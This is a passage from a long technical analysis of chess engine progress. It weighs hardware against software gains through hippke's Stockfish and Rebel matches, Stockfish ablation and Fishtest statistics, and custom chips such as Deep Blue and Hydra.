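The date could be off by most of a decade, and it depends as much on the thinking time as on the choice of estimate. But at tournament pace, even the most cautious row gives a desktop PC from before the Deep Blue match, so hippke's original conclusion is better supported than the exact year.

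It also fits the recollections of Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on several engines. In *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, he recalled that the program Rexchess, running on a 25 MHz 486 in about 1990, had held its own in blitz against grandmasters rated in the 2500s. He thought engines became as strong as these grandmasters at the standard time limit in the mid-1990s. If ordinary programs of the time were that good, a much better one could plausibly have beaten the champion on similar hardware.

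### Running Stockfish on the old machines themselves

All of hippke's games took place on modern computers. Hobbyists have also tried to run Stockfish on real machines from the period, which is difficult because the old processors lack instructions that current compilers take for granted. In 2017 hammerklavier, in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, reported success after more than two years of failed attempts. Stockfish 6 was the only version that worked. Its speeds were:

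| Processor | Memory | Transposition table | Nodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 16 MB | 4 MB | about 1,000 |
| 486DX, 33 MHz | 48 MB | 16 MB | 500 to 1,000 |
| AMD 5x86, 133 MHz | 48 MB | 16 MB | 1,400 to 2,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 64 MB | 16 MB | 6,200 to 7,400 |

The figure for the 386 comes from a later post by Vincent Lejeune in *My Friends! here the compiled files tested! (Include Original Source Code)*, which also gives about 2,000 for the 486. That is more plausible than a 486 being no faster than a 386 at the same clock speed. hippke's speeds for the 386 and the Pentium 75 match these runs, so they were probably measured with Stockfish 6, not Stockfish 8.

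hammerklavier measured only speed. To estimate playing strength, a programmer called MikeB had modified Stockfish in 2016 to imitate a 486 by using only a small fraction of its thinking time. At 1/2,400 of the normal time, it scored 27.5 out of 40 against Zappa 1.1, an unrelated engine with a CCRL rating of 2604. MikeB calculated a performance of 2722, plus or minus 90, and thought that Stockfish on a real 486 might reach 2700 to 2800. But the published games in *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz?* suggest that the slowdown did not work as intended. MikeB played them at an even stronger setting, 1/12,000 of the normal time, and Stockfish still took about a tenth of a second per move in games of a minute plus one second per move. It should have taken less than a millisecond.

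By 2020, Lejeune had a better basis for an estimate. Later in the *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* thread, he noted that a version close to Stockfish 11 was rated around 3035 at 20,000 nodes per second. From this he estimated that Stockfish 11 would be rated between 2900 and 2950 on a Pentium 75, where it would search about 6,000 nodes per second.

Newer versions need even fewer nodes. One poster in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* predicted in 2020 that Stockfish would never reach grandmaster level at 100 nodes per second. EvilNalu (2025), in *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess*, tested Stockfish 17.1 at very low speeds and concluded that it becomes superhuman at around 100 nodes per second. The two may have assumed different thinking times. EvilNalu also found that version 17.1 searches 35 percent as many nodes per second as Stockfish 6 on the same machine. At that ratio,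 a 386 would search about 350 nodes per second, which EvilNalu considered enough for a rating above 3000.

A 386 could not run Stockfish 17.1 without a lot of new programming, because the engine's neural network would not fit in memory. Even the first Stockfish network had about 20 megabytes of weights, according to a participant in the 2020 discussion, while Lejeune recalled that a typical 486 had 4 to 8 megabytes of memory. Smaller networks are possible, and Roman Zhukov, in *The future of computer chess* (2025), pointed to Minifish, an NNUE engine that compresses to less than 64 kilobytes. How strong such an engine would be on a 386 remains unknown, because matches on slow modern PCs do not reproduce the 386's memory limits.

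In the same discussion, Thorsten Czub challenged today's programmers to beat Ed Schröder's program for an early-1990s chess computer with a 5 MHz processor, 64 kilobytes of program memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory. SSDF rates it at 1950. Uri Blass guessed that modern knowledge would add at least 200 points on the same hardware, but that nobody would do the work unpaid. Until somebody does, matches with existing engines will tend to understate what modern ideas could achieve on old machines.

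### The experiment that Christiano wanted

Christiano had anticipated this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which proposed two matches, the first at the old engine's native strength and the second at the new engine's. For the first, he wanted the tester to choose whichever modern engine worked best on a tiny computer, even if another was best on a large one.

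He suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old engine and the version of Stockfish that won season 20 of TCEC, a long-running computer tournament, as the new one. Each would get the hardware and thinking time it had used in its championship. He preferred ordinary microprocessors because comparing a very expensive old machine with a cheap modern one would make the measure of speed unclear.

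Several controls were meant to keep hardware gains from being counted as software gains. On the old hardware, the new engine should have no more memory than the old machine had. Christiano was unsure how memory should grow as the old engine sped up, and suggested keeping the ratio of memory to speed constant. He also wanted to remove opening books, endgame tables (stored solutions for positions with few pieces) and learned evaluations if creating them had taken more computing power than the old engine's developers could have used. If that was impossible, the tester should at least measure how much they strengthened play. Games against a third engine would show whether the two engines' results against each other were misleading.

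Christiano offered $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment and at least $1,000 for any plausible one. A commenter pointed him to hippke's 2020 work, which he considered about half of what he wanted. He still wanted tests of old engines on new hardware, better controls for memory and endgame tables, and enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

Before running those tests, hippke made a quick estimate in the comments. Stockfish had gained 700 points in about eight years on constant hardware. Over the same period, hippke wrote, computers had become about 400 times faster, which was worth 375 points at 70 per doubling. From this, hippke concluded that computing power was responsible for 70 percent of the gain and software for 30 percent, then swapped the two figures when Christiano asked whether they were the wrong way round.

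Another error remained in hippke's calculation. A 400-fold increase in computing power is 8.6 doublings, which would add 605 points, not 375. A gain of 375 points corresponds to an increase of about 40-fold, which is also what eight years of doubling every 18 months would give. Software's share is then 700/(700 + 375), or 65 percent, which hippke rounded up to 70. With a 400-fold increase, it would have been 54 percent. Both percentages depend on the 700-point figure for software, which probably came from Stockfish's self-tests and may therefore be inflated.

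### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Later that month, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, would have to be 32 times faster to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, with an uncertainty of 30 to 35. To measure the improvement in hardware, hippke compared a good processor under $1,000 from each year, an Intel i7-4770K and an AMD 5950X. Stockfish searched 10 million nodes per second on the first and 78 million on the second, about an 8-fold increase. A factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of 8 is three, so by this measure software supplied five of the eight doublings, or 63 percent of the progress.

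hippke arrived at a wider range of 50 to 70 percent by using Elo. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when it became 8 times faster. This was 50 percent of the 379 points between the two versions on CCRL's list and 30 percent of the 631 points in the project's self-tests. hippke therefore credited hardware with 30 to 50 percent of the progress and software with the rest.

This calculation leaves something out. CCRL and the project both compare versions on equal hardware, so the 379 and 631 points are software gains alone. Total progress from Stockfish 3 on the PC of 2013 to Stockfish 13 on the PC of 2021 also includes the 189 points from faster hardware. Adding them gives software a larger share:

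| Software gain on equal hardware | Total with 189 points from hardware | Software's share | Share by hippke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 379 points, from CCRL | 568 | 67% | 50% |
| 631 points, from self-tests | 820 | 77% | 70% |

The lower figure, 67 percent, agrees well with the 63 percent from counting doublings. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. If three doublings closed 189 points of a 631-point gap, two more would have had to close the other 442. With CCRL's gap, they would have had to close 190, still more per doubling than the first three. The real gap under hippke's conditions may therefore have been even smaller than CCRL's. It would have been 315 points if each of the five doublings was worth 63, the average for the first three.

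This experiment therefore supports two thirds better than one half, but only for fast games. hippke played at 30 seconds per game or less and strongly assumed that the result would also hold for longer games. It might not, because the old version could gain less from each doubling of computing power at higher speeds and so need more than 32 times as much. The games also began without an opening book, which makes draws between strong engines more likely.

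Christiano then asked for the reverse test. hippke fixed Stockfish 3 at 10 million nodes per move and lowered Stockfish 13's limit until the two engines were equal, which happened at 375,000 nodes per move. That is a factor of about 27, which hippke rounded to 30, but the match had only ten games.

The two tests may have been too similar for their nearly equal factors to show that Stockfish gained little from adaptation between 2013 and 2021. hippke's laptop searched 750,000 nodes per second. If Stockfish 13 had 10 seconds for 40 moves in the first test, as in hippke's sample command, it searched about 190,000 nodes per move, against 375,000 in the second. Both tests would then have compared the engines at almost the same strength, so similar factors would not be surprising.

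### Rebel 6, which lost a thousand games

To go back further than 2013, hippke needed a 1990s engine that could communicate with modern testing software. Fritz was the first choice, but versions before 2001 were incompatible with it. Rebel 6, by Ed Schröder, worked with it through a converter. SSDF had rated Rebel 6 at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1996.

In the first run, Rebel lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish. Such a result gives a minimum for the gap between two engines but no estimate of its size. hippke took Stockfish 13's rating of 3544, which is 1,129 points above Rebel's old rating, and expected one draw in 2,199 games. The Elo formula gives a different figure:

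1/(1 + 10^(1129/400)) ≈ 0.0015 points per game

That is 1.5 points in 1,000 games. If Rebel scored only by drawing, it would draw about three games in 1,000. At that rate, it would still lose every game in about 5 percent of 1,000-game matches.

hippke later ran 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13 on rented computers. Rebel drew 18, all with White, and lost the rest. hippke calculated a gap of 941 points, plus or minus 63. At that draw rate, the 1,000 straight losses in the first run would have had a one-in-12,000 chance, so the conditions of the two runs must have differed. Neither run used an opening book, so the engines may have repeated much the same games, which would make both results less certain than if all the games were different.

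hippke then took a rating of 3630 for Stockfish 13 and subtracted 941, which gave Rebel a rating of 2689 on the modern machine, 274 points more than on the Pentium. The total gap between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish on the new one was 1,215 points. hippke attributed 23 percent of it to hardware and 77 percent to software.

The 274 points do not measure the gain from faster hardware, though, because the time controls also differed. SSDF's rating came from games at 180 seconds per move. In hippke's match, each engine had 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move, or about 2.1 seconds per move. Scaling up from its speed on a Pentium 75, Stockfish would search about 7,400 nodes per second on a 90 MHz Pentium, or 1.3 million in 180 seconds. On one core of the rented computer, it searched 1.5 million nodes per second, or 3.2 million in 2.1 seconds. By this measure, Rebel had only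 about 2.4 times as much computing power per move as in 1996. hippke assumed a 200-fold increase and wondered why it had added only 274 points.

hippke counted 17.5 million nodes per move for the modern match, which is hard to square with the time limit, but even that would be an increase of only 13 times. Besides, the 2415 is on SSDF's scale and the 3630 on CCRL's. An unknown part of the 274 points could simply be the difference between the two scales.

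From these tests hippke concluded that hardware's share falls with the length of the period, from about 50 percent over ten years to about 22 percent over 25. Most of that fall arises because hippke divided the hardware gain by total progress for Rebel but by the software gain alone for Stockfish 3. Dividing by total progress in both cases gives 23 percent for Rebel and 33 percent for Stockfish 3, using CCRL's gap, though the Rebel figure is unreliable.

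Varying the time per move gave a more useful result. Rebel with 21 seconds per move on hippke's laptop was about as strong as Stockfish 13 with 0.026 seconds, so Rebel needed about 800 times as long. The comparison doesn't depend on ratings, but hippke called the match approximate and did not say how many games it included.

### The gain at 1995 strength and at later strengths

hippke also made graphs for Fritz, the engine that Christiano had originally proposed, but did not publish them. Christiano later summarized them in a comment. He compared Fritz with Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, to leave out the effect of computing power spent on training.

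Modern software would have cut the computing power needed to match the 1995 champion's strength by a factor of about 50. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of computing power by a factor of far more than 1,000. That is 5.6 doublings for software and at least 10 for hardware, so software accounts for at most 36 percent of the combined improvement. At the strength of 2015 engines, software is far more important than hardware, because old engines barely reach that level however much computing power they get.

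Another test at high strength supports the same conclusion. In *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*, Zhukov matched a Stockfish version from April 2020, also without a neural network, against Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005. Both ran on one core of an Intel i5. Stockfish had 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move, and Fruit had about 1,000 times as much, 140 minutes plus 40 seconds per move. In a 60-move game, Stockfish would have an average of 0.17 seconds per move and Fruit three minutes. Zhukov later posted a result at those odds in *The future of computer chess*, where another member said Fruit had been "crushed."

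The matches can be lined up by how strong the play was, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column divides the years between the two engines by the number of doublings in the gain:

| Old engine | New engine | Conditions | Compute-equivalent gain | Years per doubling from software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz, 1995 | Stockfish 8, 2016 | Strength of the 1995 champion | about 50 | 3.7 |
| Shredder 6, 2002 | Komodo 8, 2014 | Komodo at 64,000 nodes per move | 44 to 80 | 1.9 to 2.2 |
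| Rebel 6, 1996 | Stockfish 13, 2021 | Rebel at 21 seconds per move on a laptop | about 800 | 2.6 |
| Deep Shredder 10, 2006 | Komodo 8, 2014 | Shredder on a desktop, 15 minutes plus 10 seconds | probably over 50 | under 1.4 |
| Fruit 2.1, 2005 | Stockfish, April 2020 | Fruit at 3 minutes per move on an i5 | over 1,000 | under 1.5 |
| Stockfish 3, 2013 | Stockfish 13, 2021 | Fast games | 32 | 1.6 |

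The matches involved different engines and periods, and some had very few games. Stockfish 13 also has a neural network, which the other new engines lack. Still, software progress looks slowest when the engines are compared at the old engine's strength and fastest when they are compared at modern strength.

Adaptation is one explanation. But the gain can also rise with strength when there is no adaptation at all, simply because extra speed is worth less and less to every engine. One reader of Christiano's summary suggested a rough formula in which an engine's rating grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, plus a software term that rises steadily over time. hippke had also fitted a double logarithm to the results for Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3. With computing power C in nodes per move, the formula is

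R = k·ln(ln C) + s

where k is the same for all engines and s is higher for newer ones. The new engine is then ahead of the old one by the same number of points at every speed, so there is no interaction between hardware and software. To make up a fixed number of points, however, the old engine has to multiply ln C by a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.5, the old engine needs C^1.5 nodes to match the new engine at C nodes, and the gain is C^0.5:

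| New engine's nodes per move | Nodes the old engine needs | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 trillion | 10,000 |

A larger gain in Christiano's second match than in his first would therefore not by itself show that programmers had adapted their engines to bigger computers. The tester would also need to compare the two engines at equal speed, on both the old hardware and the new, to see whether the rating gap between them had widened.

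## What happens when single techniques are removed or added

Matches between engines from different years measure the combined effect of all the changes to a program. To find out what one technique is worth, programmers switch it off, leave everything else unchanged and see how many rating points the engine loses over thousands of games at equal time. VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, did this for the main parts of Stockfish's search, one at a time. Each test took 60,000 games and had a statistical error of about 1.8 rating points.

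Most of these tests use the Stockfish project's "short" games, with 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move. Its "long" games allow 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move.

Engines with and without a technique have to be compared at equal time, because many techniques trade accuracy for speed. Stockfish has an option to work out its two best moves instead of one. At a fixed depth of 18 plies, using this option made the engine 46 rating points stronger. In long games at equal time, it made version 15.1 weaker by 97 points.

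### What the techniques do to the search

Null-move pruning, in which one side skips its turn, saves nodes because the search that follows is much shallower. In Stockfish, a search with 12 plies left typically shrinks to four or fewer. Some engines then repeat the shallow search without skipping the turn, to guard against positions where a player would prefer not to move. kbhearn and Corbit explain in *What is verification search & what is it for ?* that the repeat search fixes some problem positions but adds little strength.

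Late move reductions save nodes by searching moves that come late in the engine's ordering less deeply. If the shallower search returns a score above alpha, the engine classically searches the move again at full depth, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions*. Because of this second search, wrongly reducing a move often only wastes some time. Most programs don't reduce captures, promotions or checks.

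Futility pruning skips moves that seem unable to raise the score enough. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Futility Pruning* describes the original form, in which an engine with one ply left to search adds a generous margin to its evaluation of the position and skips a quiet move if the total is still not above alpha. Stockfish also uses the idea in reverse, and stops searching a position without trying any move if its evaluation is above beta by a wide enough margin.

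Move ordering produces earlier cutoffs and also determines which moves the engine searches less deeply or skips. Stockfish keeps a running score, called history, for moves that have worked well elsewhere in the tree, and uses it for both purposes.

Extensions make the engine search more nodes. In a singular extension, the engine runs a shallower search on every move except the one ranked best so far. If the other moves all turn out clearly worse, it searches the top-ranked move at least one ply deeper, because the evaluation of the position depends heavily on it.

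### Removal values for Crafty and Stockfish

Hyatt tested several search techniques in Crafty. Removing null move and late move reductions together made the engine about 120 points weaker. In the thread that CRoberson started, Hyatt also reported that futility pruning and razoring helped Crafty very little. In razoring, an engine that is far behind in a position goes straight to the quiescence search. Removing the extension for checks made Crafty 20 to 30 points weaker.

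The Stockfish project has repeated its removal tests several times. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, used 20,000 short games per test, with an error of 3 points. bmc4 (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211221-1247*, used the same number, with an error of 1.8. The programmers record the results as comments in the engine's code, which supply the last column here:

| Technique removed | 2018 | January 2020 | December 2021 |
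|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning at shallow depth | about 170 | about 200 | 98 |
| Late move reductions | | | 98 |
| Singular extensions | 60 | | 58 |
| Futility pruning (the reverse form) | about 30 | about 50 | 25 |
| Null move | | | 22 |
| Razoring | 2 | | |

Removing null move, the technique that Hyatt thought most programmers would put first, lowered Stockfish's rating by only 22 points. Null move may still have been a major invention, because by 2021 Stockfish had many other ways to avoid searching hopeless positions, and these could make up for much of the loss.

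The values for both kinds of pruning halved between 2020 and 2021. Stockfish had switched to NNUE by then, but part of the fall is probably due to more draws, which make every gap smaller. With 20,000 games, a draw rate of about 60 percent would give an error of 3 points, and a rate of about 85 percent would give 1.8 points. Singular extensions kept their value despite this, so they had probably become more important relative to pruning. For a later round, FauziAkram (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230325-0820*, used unbalanced openings, which reduce draws.

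The entry for pruning at shallow depth covers six separate rules, such as skipping quiet moves once the engine has tried enough others and skipping captures that lose material. According to the code, the engine loses 9, 9, 7, 3, 2 and 0 points when these rules are removed one at a time. These losses add up to 30 points, but the engine loses 98 when all six are removed together, because when only one rule is missing, the other five skip most of the moves it would have skipped. By contrast, the separate values for extensions add up to nearly the full effect. Singular extensions are worth 58 points and the two smaller kinds 1 and 0, while the engine loses 66 points without any extensions.

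### Two techniques, four engines

Suppose a search has 100 branches of equal size. Technique A skips 60 of them and technique B also skips 60, but 50 of these are the same branches. Together they skip 70. If the skipped branches never matter and each doubling of speed is worth 70 points, the ratings are:

| Engine | Branches searched | Speedup | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 100 | 1 | 0 |
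| A only | 40 | 2.5 | 93 |
| B only | 40 | 2.5 | 93 |
| Both | 30 | 3.3 | 122 |

The complete engine loses 122 − 93 = 29 points when either A or B is removed. These two losses add up to 58 points, less than half of the 122 points gained from using both techniques. Adding each technique separately to the bare engine gains 93 points, and these two gains add up to 186, more than the actual total of 122. If the gains are credited in the order the programmer added the techniques, the first gets 93 points and the second gets 29.

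Techniques can also reinforce each other. Late move reductions depend on good move ordering, because with poor ordering the engine reduces the search depth of good moves along with bad ones. Suppose better ordering alone gains 60 points, reductions alone lose 20, and the two together gain 140. Removing the ordering then loses 140 + 20 = 160 points, and removing the reductions loses 140 − 60 = 80. These losses add up to 240 points, although the total gain was 140.

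Improvements to Stockfish have replaced most of the benefit it once got from stored endgame tables. The Stockfish project tested ten versions in short games, with and without the same six-piece tables. The tables added 14 to 17 points to every version from 6 to 11, but only 7 to version 12, the first release with NNUE, and 2.7 to version 15. Each figure has an error of about 1.5 points. The benefit shrank because the newer versions played endgames better on their own.

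Don, the Komodo programmer, wrote in CRoberson's thread that he suspected an engine with heavy reductions could do without extensions for checks. Since it never reduces checks, it already searches them more deeply than other moves.

### An engine tuned around its parts

A removal test leaves the engine's other settings tuned for a technique that is no longer there, so the loss is usually larger than it would be if the programmers retuned the engine. Likewise, an added technique usually gains less before retuning than after it. In *Is razoring useless in modern engines ?*, Feh reported that razoring had no measurable value in the engine Ethereal, with results of −0.9 points in fast games and +0.5 in slower ones, each with an error of 1.8. Another forum member suggested that if razoring had worked in the past, it might only need new margins.

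The value of a technique can change considerably, as when Stockfish's futility pruning rose from 30 points to 50 between two tests. According to VandeVondele, only the margins in the pruning code had changed, and he attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search. Hyatt had a similar experience with Crafty. He made the quiescence search look at some checks, which stopped the null move from overlooking certain mates. This let him use a larger null-move reduction everywhere, which brought a further gain. Nobody could say how much of that gain came from the checks and how much from the null move.

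The value of a technique also changes with the time limit. When VandeVondele tested two techniques at several time limits, the value of futility pruning varied a good deal while that of singular extensions hardly did, the opposite of what he had expected. More recently, Chaly (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250112-2025*, weakened a rule that makes Stockfish search less deeply when it has no stored move for a position. This made Stockfish stronger at longer time limits, but in 50,000 short games it lost 2.9 ± 1.6 points. FauziAkram (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454*, retuned the search for very long games, and the results of two tests in such games work out to gains of 3 and 4 points. The same settings lost between 5 and 6 points in short games. Both changes improve the software only for users with enough computing power.

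The choice of opponent also affects the measured loss. Stockfish's removal tests match the complete engine against a copy that lacks one technique, so self-play may inflate the losses. Hyatt tested Crafty against other programs, some stronger and some weaker, which is another reason not to compare his 120 points with Stockfish's figures. He also pointed out that his method cannot measure very large losses, such as from removing the whole evaluation function, because Crafty would then lose nearly every game to its usual opponents. Don avoided this problem by including engines of intermediate strength.

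### How Fishtest decides what to keep

Most of the changes that Stockfish's programmers decide on are worth about one rating point. Gary Linscott created Fishtest in early 2013 to test such changes by playing each one against the current version, according to *Stockfish Progression*. By the release of Stockfish 16, Fishtest could spread its tests over tens of thousands of processor cores.

Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It compares two hypotheses, that the change has a small gain and that it has none (or an even smaller one), and keeps updating the log-likelihood ratio:

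LLR = ln(probability of the results under the larger gain / probability under the smaller gain)

Games continue until the LLR reaches +2.94, when the change passes, or −2.94, when it fails. The limit is ln(0.95/0.05), so when a change passes, the results are 19 times as likely under the larger gain as under the smaller one. If either hypothesis is exactly right, the risk of a wrong decision is about 5 percent. An obviously good or bad change needs few games, but one whose effect lies between the two hypotheses can take hundreds of thousands.

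According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change normally has to pass a test in short games and then another in long ones. In 2025 the two hypotheses compared were gains of 0 and 2 for short games, and 0.5 and 2.5 for long games. These gains are measured on a scale that adjusts for how much results vary, and the equivalent gains in ordinary Elo are about half as large.

Two changes accepted in 2025 give an idea of the size of the gains. One, in the change log *Stockfish* (2025), gained 3.4 points over 31,648 short games and 1.2 over 177,720 long ones. The other, by Xu (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250426-1943*, needed 400,470 long games to pass. It won 102,068 and lost 101,012, a gain of 0.9 points. Such measured gains tend to be slightly too high because a test stops when the change looks good.

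Fishtest also routinely tests removals. A programmer who wants to delete something only has to show that the engine has probably not become weaker. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250702-1631*, simplified one term in the futility pruning after 536,590 games. In the long games, the simpler version won 60,801 and lost 60,802. Even recent additions tend to be removed this way once they no longer help. Stockfish 16.1 introduced a second, smaller network to score easily decided positions quickly. Stockfish 19 dropped it and played better in positions that the small network had misjudged.

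### How the small gains add up

For version 15, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, and volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. If all 13,000 changes had been worthless, about 30 would still have passed two tests, each with a 5 percent error rate. Most of the 200 were therefore probably real improvements or harmless simplifications.

The gains from individual changes were still very small. In a tournament between releases, with games of five seconds plus 0.05 seconds per move, version 15 was 42 to 74 points ahead of version 14, depending on the openings. That is an average of at most 0.4 points for each change kept. Some of the changes were simplifications, which aren't meant to gain anything, and others overlapped.

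The project measures the combined effect of its changes with regression tests, in which the current version plays an older release. In August 2020, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, such a test had 40,000 games, enough to bring the error down to about 2 points. That is too coarse to detect a typical change but precise enough to measure several months of progress. A result is sometimes lower than the previous one, but Stockfish's documentation advises against treating this as a loss of strength if the error ranges overlap.

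The latest releases have each gained about as much as the one before:

| Release | Largest gain over the previous whole-numbered release |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 50 |
| Stockfish 17 | 46 |
| Stockfish 18 | 46 |
| Stockfish 19 | 44 |

Part of these gains came with intermediate releases. Stockfish 16.1 was up to 27 points stronger than version 16, and Stockfish 17.1 was up to 20 points stronger than version 17. The four gains in the table add up to 186 points, but that total probably overstates the improvement against other engines, because each figure is a maximum and comes from self-play. Still, the project shows no sign of running out of improvements. Version 18 appeared on 31 January 2026 (VandeVondele, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*), and version 19 followed seven months later. In independent tests, Pohl has since rated a development version 9 points above version 19.

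### Better search, better evaluation and faster code

Software can make an engine stronger by choosing better which positions to search, scoring them more accurately, or doing the same calculations faster. The switch to NNUE in 2020 made Stockfish's scoring more accurate but cut its speed by about half, and the engine still gained about 90 points. In measurements from fast games, Stockfish gains 100 to 150 points per doubling of speed, so the lower speed alone should have reduced its rating by that much. The better evaluation must therefore have added roughly 190 to 240 points at an equal number of nodes.

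In the five-second tournament, Stockfish 12 was 174 points stronger than Stockfish 11 with two sets of openings and 217 points stronger with a third. Part of this gain came from several months of work on the search, so the gain from NNUE alone was smaller.

Search and evaluation are also hard to separate. Futility pruning relies on the evaluation to decide what to skip, so a more accurate evaluation makes the pruning safer. Stockfish 18 uses "correction history", which adjusts the evaluation according to patterns the engine finds while it searches. The announcement lists this technique under search, but it could equally be listed under evaluation.

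Faster code is the easiest of the three to isolate, because the engine chooses the same moves at a given number of nodes. The Stockfish project has measured what small speedups are worth. For speedups below about 5 percent,

gain in short games = 2.10 × speedup in percent

gain in long games = 1.43 × speedup in percent

A 3 percent speedup should therefore add about 6 points in short games and 4 in long ones. The formulas don't hold for large speedups. For a doubling of speed, the short-game formula would give 210 points, well above the 150 implied by the project's own test of a 16 percent speedup. The formulas may also overestimate the gain for recent versions. In the five-second tournament, a 20 percent difference in thinking time was worth 40 points to Stockfish 11 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15.

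The same code change can also bring different speedups on different processors. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250112-2021* (2025) records a January 2025 change that made the engine 1.7 percent faster on an AMD Ryzen 9 5950X, 1.0 percent faster on an older Intel i7 and 0.7 percent faster on a Raspberry Pi 5, without changing its choice of moves. By the formula for short games, these speedups correspond to 3.6, 2.2 and 1.5 points, respectively.

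## What chess machines with special chips achieved against ordinary computers

Between the late 1970s and the mid-2000s, a few teams built processors that only played chess. Their machines searched far faster than the ordinary computers of the time, so their results give some evidence of how much speed improves play. But the builders also changed the search and the evaluation from one machine to the next, which makes the effect of speed hard to isolate.

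Most of the speeds below come from the designers. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) covers the machines up to Deep Thought. Hsu (1999) describes Deep Blue, and the University of Siegen's *Computer Chess* page covers Hydra. Many of the tournament scores come from Regan.

| Machine | Custom hardware | Positions per second | Results or rating | Leading rival on general-purpose processors |
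|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1982–83 | Hardwired circuits | enough for about 8 plies | First computer with a national master's rating (2200) | Cray Blitz, 1983 world champion |
| HiTech, 1985–88 | 64 chips, one per square | 120,000 | North American champion in 1985, above 2400 in 1988 | Cray Blitz, 100,000 per second, 1986 world champion on tiebreak |
| ChipTest, 1987 | One chip for generating moves | 400,000 to 500,000 | North American champion, won every game | Cray Blitz, which lost to ChipTest |
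| Deep Thought, 1988–89 | Two chess processors on one circuit board | 750,000 | Rated 2552, 5 out of 5 at the 1989 world championship | Cray Blitz, 3.5 out of 5 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 complete chess chips | 200 million | 3.5–2.5 against Kasparov | PC programs, roughly 140,000 to 350,000 per second |
| Hydra, 2004–05 | 32 reprogrammable chips | 85 million | 5.5–0.5 against the grandmaster Michael Adams | Shredder, Fritz and Junior |

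Custom chips were by far the cheapest way to get speed in the 1980s. ChipTest's parts were worth $500 to $1,000, yet it searched at least four times as many positions per second as Cray Blitz, which got its speed from a supercomputer.

Custom machines also sometimes lost to ordinary processors. In 1995 Fritz won the world computer championship on a PC, while the entry from IBM's team scored 3.5 out of 5. That entry was probably Deep Thought 2, which searched 3 to 5 million positions per second. Regan lists it as Deep Blue, the team's next machine, but Deep Blue's chips debuted in 1996. Five games are too few to tell much about the strength of either entry.

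### Moves and evaluation in circuits

Software usually generates moves by working through the pieces one after another. The Deep Blue chip has a grid of 64 circuits, one for each square, that all work at once. According to Hsu, the grid finds a capture in two steps. First, every piece of the side to move sends signals along its lines of attack, and the signals pass through empty squares until they reach a piece. If it is an enemy piece, the circuit on its square raises a priority signal, which is higher for more valuable pieces, and a network across the board selects the highest. If this is the queen, its square then sends signals outward along every line from which a piece could attack it. The pieces that can capture the queen match these signals, and the network selects the least valuable of them, perhaps a pawn.

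The chip therefore tries pawn takes queen first, which is the kind of move ordering that alpha-beta needs. To find the next move, it masks the captures it has already tried and repeats the procedure. The basic method comes from Belle, and in 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a student at Carnegie Mellon University, refined it to fit on a single chip with about 36,000 transistors. That chip processed up to two million moves per second, ten times as many as HiTech's 64 chips combined.

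The later Deep Blue chip also evaluates positions. One part of the evaluation takes one clock cycle and covers the large, simple terms, such as the values of the pieces on their squares. Another part takes 11 cycles because it scans the board one file at a time. It looks up values for king safety, pins, pawn structure and many other features in more than 40 small memories and adds them. The chip needs this slower part in only about 15 percent of positions. On average, the chip spends about ten cycles on a position, or a little under half a millionth of a second.

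Each new evaluation term slows a software engine, but on a chip it takes up space and need not slow the search at all. Donninger and Lorenz (2004) describe the same advantage in Hydra. The chip can also use methods that would be wasteful in software. To detect a repetition, for instance, it compares the current position with the last 32 positions, whereas a PC engine looks up one entry in a hash table.

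Deep Blue combined its 480 chips with 30 ordinary IBM processors. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 processors then searched the next four, which multiplied it by another thousand, and the chips searched the last four, including the quiescence search. The ordinary processors handled less than 1 percent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, so programmers could put elaborate search rules into the software without slowing the machine down. Deep Blue looked about 40 plies ahead along forcing lines.

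Only a small part of Deep Blue's speed advantage came from the special circuits. One early chip ran at 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed because of a hardware bug and a low clock rate. Hsu says this was about the speed of the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. A chip at full speed was therefore 7 to 14 times as fast as the PC, and the complete machine was about 600 to 1,400 times as fast. The rest of the lead came from using many chips, and anyone with enough money could have bought many ordinary processors too.

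### Two hundred points for ten times the speed

In 1995, C. J. Tan of the Deep Blue team stated a planning rule that every tenfold increase in speed adds 200 rating points, or 60 per doubling. Thompson and colleagues quote the rule and call it similar to their own estimate of 242 points per tenfold increase. But at 200 points, growth in computing power accounts for 28 of the 37.6 points that engines gained each year, or 74 percent instead of 90.

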